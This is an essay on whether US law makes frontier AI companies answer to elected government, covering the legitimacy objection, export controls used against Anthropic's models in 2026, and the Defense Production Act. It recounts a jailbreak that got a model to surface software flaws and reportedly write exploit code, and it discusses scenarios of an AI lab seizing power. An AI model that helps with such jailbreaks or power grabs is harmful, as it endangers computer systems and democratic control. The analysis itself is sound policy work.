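# Do AI companies already answer to elected government? Existing law and the legitimacy of private control over decisive AI

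## What is the legitimacy objection, and how does existing law answer it?

Private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead. Voters did not elect the people who run these companies. Many in the industry expect their models to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, and that expectation has revived an old question in political theory about whether a private body may hold power on the scale of a state's.

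The legitimacy objection is that a private company has no right to hold decisive power, because the public did not choose the company and cannot remove it. Decisive power means an ability, military or otherwise, so great that no other actor, including the company's own government, could reliably resist it. A common answer, the reply from existing law, is that AI companies already answer to elected authority, meaning legislatures, elected executives and the agencies that act under them. Public law binds these companies as it binds any other firm, through export controls, emergency production powers, security clearances, antitrust, corporate law and criminal law. The reply mainly concerns American law, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns the London-based Google DeepMind, have their headquarters in the United States.

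### The objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the objection in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him, and he later turned the essays into a hedge fund's investment thesis, according to Fortune (2025).

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Aschenbrenner expects them to invent weapons so fast that a lead of months could decide a war, and thinks the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Whoever commands the system would then command the strongest military force in the country. In a private lab that person is the chief executive, and Aschenbrenner finds it "quite plausible" that a chief executive could overthrow the US government. Subordinates' refusal to cooperate is one of the things that ordinarily stops a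 coup, but the executive would not need willing staff, because AI would by then do most of the employees' work.

Aschenbrenner then argues that superintelligence would be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon, and that democratic societies have decided that elected governments should control the military. He adds that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state's power for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". This apparently refers to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

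Most of the chapter is a forecast that the government will take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone likes it. Aschenbrenner says twice that this main claim is descriptive. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud providers and government, than to soldiers seizing the labs. He also notes that private firms are allowed to make components of nuclear weapons but never to possess a finished one, so even his government project would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction.

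The legitimacy objection is only the normative part of Aschenbrenner's argument, the claim that superintelligence *should* not be under the sole command of a "random CEO". This claim could be right even if the forecast is wrong, and a government might take over a lab without any right to do so. Aschenbrenner gives a democratic ground for the claim, that the public has a right to decide who commands its military, and a practical one, that the state has restraints that have worked and the labs do not. Either ground could hold without the other. The practical ground is easier to challenge, because Aschenbrenner concedes that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and is not confident that a government project would be competent. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively concludes against a single Western project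 because centralising development would increase the risk of concentrated power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) But another Forethought piece, *AGI and World Government*, takes seriously the scenario in which the first developer of AGI becomes a de facto world government, and argues that this makes a government-led project, preferably by a coalition of democracies, more desirable than a private one.

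The objection moved from essays into politics in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed any lawful use. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that Anthropic was asking to make a decision that belonged to Congress and the president, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "not elected and not accountable to the public". Thompson quoted Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who said people have the right "to elect and unelect the authorities making these decisions". Thompson's own argument was mostly about power rather than rights. He argued that no government will tolerate a rival power base on its territory, so a company that builds one should expect its government to subdue it.

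The economics writer Noah Smith took that thought further in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argued that if a private force can defeat the state, the state is no longer physically able to make laws. This claim about power does not show that private control is wrong, but it bears directly on the reply that existing law already governs AI companies, because every statute depends on a government strong enough to enforce it.

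The objection concerns a power that companies do not yet hold but may come to hold. Thompson says that the models of March 2026 did not rival the US military. But Amodei grants part of the case against companies like his own. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he observes that AI companies lack the legitimacy of a state, and he ranks them fourth among the actors that might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that compete in AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres.

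### The reply

A defender of existing law can accept most of the objection above and still reject its conclusion. The strongest version of this argument starts from the fact that a company exists because a government granted it a charter, and can hold property and make contracts only because courts will enforce its rights. Congress can pass a statute that binds every AI company in the country. Agencies can demand records, withhold licences and issue orders, prosecutors can charge executives, and judges can halt a company's conduct and jail people who defy them. Voters did not choose the head of any bank or airline either, and few people conclude that the public must own the banks. On this view, the public needs the power to set and enforce the rules companies operate under, and it holds that power through officials it can vote out. A chief executive who turned an AI model against the government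 would be committing serious crimes from the first step.

Published statements of this view are narrower and have different targets. The clearest comes from Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argued that the government should regulate AI while private firms remain independent developers. They added that the federal government "already regulates AI companies" and should enforce existing laws against concrete harms. They were opposing two plans for public ownership: Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, and President Trump's interest in federal stakes. They did not discuss a company strong enough to defy the government. They also do not want the government to use its existing powers at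 full strength. A month later, in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) asked Congress to clarify the limits of those powers so that agencies could not use export controls, procurement or informal pressure to pick winners.

Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group that favours small government, made an older version of this argument in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. It pointed to a joint statement in which the Justice Department and three other federal agencies pledged to enforce their existing laws against companies working in AI. That is a sound answer to the complaint that AI is lawless. However, the piece was arguing against licensing, and the other three agencies deal with matters such as consumer protection and job discrimination rather than coups.

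The ownership point is the strongest part of the reply, and some forecasters with no stake in it expect events to confirm it. They predict *soft nationalization*, in which the government gradually gains control of the labs through many separate legal and commercial measures while private investors keep the shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, sets out the likely stages. Mandatory reporting and testing would come first, then official permission for certain training runs and releases, then classified work and government claims on computing capacity. Outright seizure would be a last resort. If this forecast is correct, it shows that a state can control a company without owning it, but it doesn't show whether that control would be lawful or answerable to voters, or whether the company would hold its remaining power rightfully.

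### Who makes, applies and reviews the law

The reply depends on how the US Constitution divides power. Congress passes statutes, which the president signs or vetoes, and a two-thirds vote in both the House of Representatives and the Senate can override a veto. The president and the executive agencies apply the statutes, often by writing detailed regulations under them. Courts interpret the law and can block a company or an agency that breaks it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies, and it can bind a private company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power.

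Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, relied on this scheme during the dispute with Anthropic. According to a February 2026 account in Lawfare, he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that no single company may add policies of its own. The same scheme also supports a criticism of the Pentagon. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) complained that an agency and a supplier were settling such rules by haggling. Elected authority is also subject to law, and a company can win against it in court. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) notes that on March 26 a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the court's decision, in its fight over the Pentagon's decision to label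 it a supply chain risk.

States also make law, unless Congress overrides them. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report incidents, and Illinois has since enacted an AI accountability law, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026, members of Congress were still fighting over whether states should keep the power to pass such laws. AI companies take part in the lawmaking too. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

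So the government clearly has the authority to bind AI companies, but much of the law needed to use it doesn't exist. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its newest models. Afterward, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

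### What it means to answer to someone

The dispute depends on what "answer to" means, and the phrase is loose. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability more strictly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

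Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition also applies to companies. It helps the reply in one respect, because a forum can judge an actor to which it gave no authority, as courts do. The public therefore does not have to own a company or appoint its head to hold it to account.

Publishing a safety report does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because openness alone involves no particular body that can question the company. Bovens also separates accountability, which concerns what an actor has already done, from control, which includes orders and rules that steer conduct beforehand. The two overlap because people who expect a hostile judgement tend to adjust their behaviour in advance. Much of the law's deterrent effect depends on people expecting such a judgement.

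In Bovens's account of political accountability, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers and officials, and each must account to whoever delegated power to them. The objection has force because an AI company stands outside that chain, since nobody delegated its power to it. Voters can hold the company to account only through the officials who regulate it, and those officials have to know what it is doing.

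### Four tests

Four tests measure how far a law makes a company answer to elected authority. *Reach* is the conduct the law covers, *knowledge* is how officials learn of that conduct, *speed* is how fast they can act, and *force* is what makes the company comply.

Each test corresponds to a doubt someone has raised about AI. On reach, Amodei writes that much of what an AI-powered seizure of power requires would be illegal for a company, "but some of it is not impossible". His example is a company that uses its products to indoctrinate its customers. The Cairo Review says a loss of visibility, such as a jump in capability that regulators discover too late, could push Washington towards a takeover. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up in a year when the situation changes every week. Smith's point about private armies is a doubt about force.

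Laws fall into two broad kinds, depending on when they apply. Enforcement after the fact responds to a wrong that has already happened, through lawsuits, fines, prosecution or the break-up of a company. Rules in advance require permission, inspection or proof of safety before anyone builds or uses a technology.

American drug law has tried both acting after a drug is on sale and requiring proof of safety first. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Federal law did not require the company to test the product for safety. Officials could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the medicine contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and later laws added to that requirement.

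| Test | Drug maker in 1937 | Drug maker today |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | False labels and impure drugs; no duty to test for safety | Human trials, manufacture, labelling and sale |
| Knowledge | Reports from doctors whose patients had died | Trial data from the company, factory inspections, mandatory reports of serious side effects |
| Speed | Inspectors hunted for bottles already sold | Regulators have 30 days to stop a first human trial before it starts, and no sale is lawful without approval |
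| Force | Seizure and a fine | Refusal of approval, seizure, court orders, prosecution |

The change moved the burden of proof from officials, who had to find the harm themselves in 1937, to the company, which must now bring them evidence. A delay now means lost money for the company rather than deaths among patients. Knowledge is still imperfect, though. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx with full approval for five years before a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, and the company withdrew it in 2004.

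Few people worry about whether the government could force a drug company to comply with the law. If the company defies a court, marshals can seize the drugs in its warehouse, and the company can't use those drugs to stop them. But an AI company with decisive power might be able to use its AI to resist marshals who came to seize it.

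## Can export controls take a model away from its users?

Export controls are laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and knowledge to foreign countries and their citizens. Until 2026, the US government's export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. On June 12 of that year, the Commerce Department applied them to two of Anthropic's models, and within hours the company had switched both off for every user in the world. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to a model. It is the best example for those who argue that existing law already makes AI companies answer to elected government, because a leading company obeyed an order it thought mistaken. But the order's legal basis was doubtful, and American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart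 from foreign ones.

### How export controls work

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), it authorises the president to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is one within a single foreign country. The president has delegated this authority to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Export Administration Regulations. These mostly concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

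A company that wants to export something first checks the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum. The company then has to consider who the customer is and how they will use the item. The Bureau keeps a blacklist of foreign companies and individuals, called the Entity List. Under the Bureau's catch-all rules, even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows it will go into missiles, weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The company applies to the Bureau, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. The regulations generally exempt software that its maker has published for anyone to pass on, so they do little to restrict openly released AI models.

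If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer on its own staff, the law treats the release as an export to India, even if nothing crosses a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Broadly, the rule covers releases to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

The Bureau can avoid the delay of public rulemaking by sending an is-informed letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. In principle the company can apply for the licence,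 but the letter amounts to a ban until it gets one.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, when the letter came. Both models were good at finding flaws in software, a skill useful for both defending and attacking computer systems. Anthropic had therefore given Fable safeguards meant to block most requests for help with hacking.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday evening. He required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane is not a neutral source, because the law firm represented an Anthropic customer against the government. Anthropic could not reliably check its users'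 nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone and left its older ones running.

The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the dispute to a researcher at Amazon, whose findings reached officials through Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The findings were hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

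Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

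Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, this technique found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It had also let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably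 impossible for any developer, and that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a new model.

Both sides accepted that a jailbreak existed but disagreed about how much extra help it gave an attacker. The public evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company or its allies. Spencer Fane, a law firm, reports that Anthropic reproduced the results with weaker models, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. But Spencer Fane also says that the Amazon researchers got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaws, which goes beyond the bug-fixing that Anthropic described. If weaker models could do the same, restricting Anthropic alone would have done little to stop attackers. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.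 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's own quarrel with the company, which made it easier to suspect a grudge.

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 he wrote that "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed offline. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable was back online the next day. Lutnick said that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US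 interests (Fortune, 2026).

In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to looking for and addressing security risks, working with officials on standards for future releases, and reporting malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. A testing centre within Commerce examined the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and did not promise a hearing or an appeal.

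### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days after Anthropic received it, which let lawyers examine Lutnick's two legal grounds. The first was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to a "military-intelligence end use", or reach a military-intelligence agency, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, the part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

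Section 744.22 is an odd basis for a worldwide order. A Chinese spy agency would plausibly want a model that finds software flaws, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the public record gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But Lutnick's order required a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, so it applied equally to a Canadian accountant. The firm calls such a requirement "without precedent".

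A more basic difficulty is that both grounds allow control only of exports, re-exports and transfers. It isn't obvious that anything leaves the country when someone abroad types a question into Fable. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

The weights, the numbers that make up the model, are the easiest to fit into export law. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy, so giving them to a foreigner looks like an ordinary transfer of technology. But Fable's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses it, so a control on them would affect hardly anyone except the company's foreign staff, including some of the researchers Anthropic would need to fix a security problem.

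A stronger argument for the government is that some of Fable's answers might be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item they cover, and they cover some hacking tools. If Fable told a foreign user how to build one of those tools, its answer might qualify, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, thought the government's authority at least plausible on its face. The letter's text, once published, weakened the argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick named the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or the controlled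 items they might help to build.

That leaves access to the model, since Lutnick's letter treated a foreign national's use of a model as a "release" of it. Commerce's past statements count against this reading. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one, because neither need reveal the underlying technology. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau took the view that using software remotely over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the Bureau's website in June. Someone who chats with Fable sees its replies but not its weights, design or source code.

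Commerce's best answer would probably be distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do this. If enough replies can reproduce much of what a model can do, access resembles a slow transfer of the model. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to an older risk, reverse engineering. Programmers write software as readable source code, which a machine translates into object code that a computer can run. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule. Treating distillation as decisive while ignoring that risk would be strange. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation at scale may yield a more useful product than reverse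 engineering does, but it shows how the Bureau has limited the rule until now.

Anthropic might also have had a defence under the exemption for published software, which the essay suggests could cover a model already in wide use. This seems weaker than the argument about release, because the exemption is for material that people may distribute freely. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but Anthropic had not given any of them a copy to pass on.

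Congress has acted as if the Bureau lacks the power to control remote access. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to what the Bureau can regulate. Crowell & Moring (2026) explained at the time that the Bureau did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version, they said that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Freshfields reported on July 30 that the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote. A pending bill doesn't prove that the Bureau lacks the power, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has. Still, few members would have thought the bill necessary if the Bureau could write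 to a company and call remote access a release.

The bill's sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the Bureau acted on that problem without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule uses the older method of controlling the movement of hardware, even though the Bureau had told Anthropic five months earlier that access to a model was an export.

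The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, might have suited the government better because it covers transactions as well as exports. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's replies, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

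### The review that Commerce did not hold

Within a week, on June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical evaluations he had relied on, who had done them, whether other public models had the same ability, and who would decide when access could return. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, as they read section 4817(b)(2)(B), it must complete before identifying an emerging technology for control.

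Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments must be consulted on licence applications but do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. This explains why a letter is quicker than a licence. But the members had asked about the process for identifying an emerging technology, and his answer doesn't settle that question. Lutnick had relied on the emerging technology provision as well as on section 744.22, and skipping a step under one does not automatically excuse Commerce from the conditions attached to the other. Commerce may believe that interim controls can come before the identification process, but Kessler did not argue this in the testimony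 S&P Global reported.

A court could have decided these points, but the one lawsuit over the order ended before a judge ruled on the merits. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyer said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government therefore keeps a power that it has used once and never had to defend in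 court, and the next company to receive such a letter will have to decide whether to comply without knowing if the order is valid.

### What became of the control on model weights

For a time, a published export rule covered AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list, for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private.

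Accounts differ on whether and when the rule was repealed. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, the Harvard Law Review essay puts the repeal in May 2025, and Reddie, writing in June 2026, describes the entry as existing but unenforced. Commerce Department documents show that Reddie's description was correct when written. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a regulation to formally repeal it. That regulation came 18 months later, as part of the November 2026 rule on chips, in which the Bureau "formally rescinds" the Diffusion Rule and adds that it "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule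 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091, effective November 19.

So the entry was still on the list when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but his department had disowned it, and it has since been repealed. It would not have helped him much anyway, since it covered model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive. The repeal matters more for the future, because a company that wants to know in advance whether its next model needs an export licence can no longer find an entry for model weights on the list. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could use a temporary category in the regulations, 0Y521, to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would face the same threshold.

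### Fast, but narrow

Export control worked faster than ordinary rulemaking could. Officials went from a letter to a worldwide shutdown in one evening. By comparison, members of Congress first introduced a remote access bill in September 2024 and had still not finished with it in the summer of 2026. The June letter was fast because Lutnick consulted no other department formally, published nothing and heard no reply before the order took effect. But the law does not oblige officials to act, and the Bureau is not always quick. By July it had added no names to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008 according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

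The case gives mixed evidence on whether the government can discover a model's flaws on its own. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models, citing the Commerce testing centre that later examined Anthropic's fix. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had reported the flaw. If the press accounts are right, officials learned of it because a company with its own access to Fable chose to tell them. Export law would not have revealed it, because an exporter has to come forward when it wants a licence, and before June 12 nobody thought Anthropic needed one.

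The main weakness of export controls is their limited reach. An American citizen who uses an American model in the United States exports nothing, and neither does an AI company that runs its own model in its own data centre. Lutnick did not claim otherwise. Americans lost Fable because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A company that checked passports when customers signed up could have complied with the same letter and still served every American. Its American engineers could have kept using the model for research even if customers lost access.

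This matters because the legitimacy objection is mainly about what a company might itself do with a model. Suppose a lab develops a system capable of overpowering the government and shows it to no one outside. It sends nothing abroad, and it makes no deemed export as long as only citizens and permanent residents work with the technology. The catch-all rules don't cover this case either, because they too apply to exports or to support for foreign military programmes and weapons of mass destruction. Even the November rule on chips, which requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, exempts American-headquartered companies that meet certain reporting conditions.

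Commerce does have some indirect leverage inside a lab, through the lab's foreign staff. The June 12 letter barred them from both models, and a lasting ban would hurt a company that depends on researchers from abroad. But the ban would separate employees by citizenship, which has little to do with who might misuse a powerful model.

The remaining test is whether the government can enforce export-control orders. Anthropic believed the order was wrong but complied the same evening. Spencer Fane points out that violating such directives can bring criminal penalties, and Anthropic depends on customers, investors and suppliers who would not want to deal with a company openly defying the government. According to Sacks, officials had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and it refused. It complied only after they sent a legal order. Anthropic did not mention any earlier request in its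 June 12 statement, so this account rests on one side's word. If it is accurate, it suggests that the company was responding to the law rather than to pressure alone. Kessler evidently drew a similar lesson, since he told the House that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Three facts limit what we can conclude from this. Anthropic already accepted the principle, since it said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. It also expected to get the models back soon, and did. Finally, compliance was easy to check because anyone with an account could see that Fable had stopped working. Officials would have found it much harder to tell whether a foreign employee was still running Mythos on an internal server.

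Above all, Anthropic's obedience can't show how a company with decisive power would act, because Anthropic didn't have that power. In June 2026 it still had far more to lose from defying the government than from losing its best product for a few weeks.

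## Can the Defense Production Act make a company work for the government?

Export controls only let the government stop a company from supplying a model. To make a company supply one, the government would turn to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that President Truman could put civilian industry to military use. In February 2026, almost four months before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on whether he could have. The Act clearly lets the government require a company to fill its orders before other customers', but it is much less certain that the government can use it to change what the company sells. Most of the Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it again.

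### What is left of the 1950 Act

Congress had let four of the original Act's seven titles lapse by the end of 1953. One of them, Title II, had allowed the president to requisition equipment, materials or factories for defence and pay the owners. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain.

The Act's power to compel companies is in Title I. Officials use it mainly through rated orders, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other work. The company puts the same rating on orders to its own suppliers, so the priority extends down the supply chain. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company normally has 10 or 15 working days, depending on the rating, to accept an order or reject it on one of a few permitted grounds.

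Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who may have them and for what use. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Presidents have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, cited by Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

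Title III gives officials little power over an AI company that doesn't want government money, because it works through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, most of it for the pandemic. In October 2026 President Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

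Title VII lets officials demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that Trump has since rescinded. Title VII also protects competitors from antitrust suits when they cooperate under agreements the government has approved. Before officials can sponsor such agreements, the Act requires a finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Trump made that finding on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said days later that the aim was to let suppliers work together and "essentially collude", according to Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion'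 through Defense Production Act*. AI labs that wanted to coordinate on security could in principle ask for the same protection, but Title VII can't make them join an agreement.

### The February ultimatum

The dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic began over a contract to supply Claude to the Pentagon, which had agreed to a usage policy that ruled out certain applications. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to keep working for the military but refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

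The Pentagon argued that a supplier may not add its own rules to the law. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI. Officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. Anthropic also argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision.

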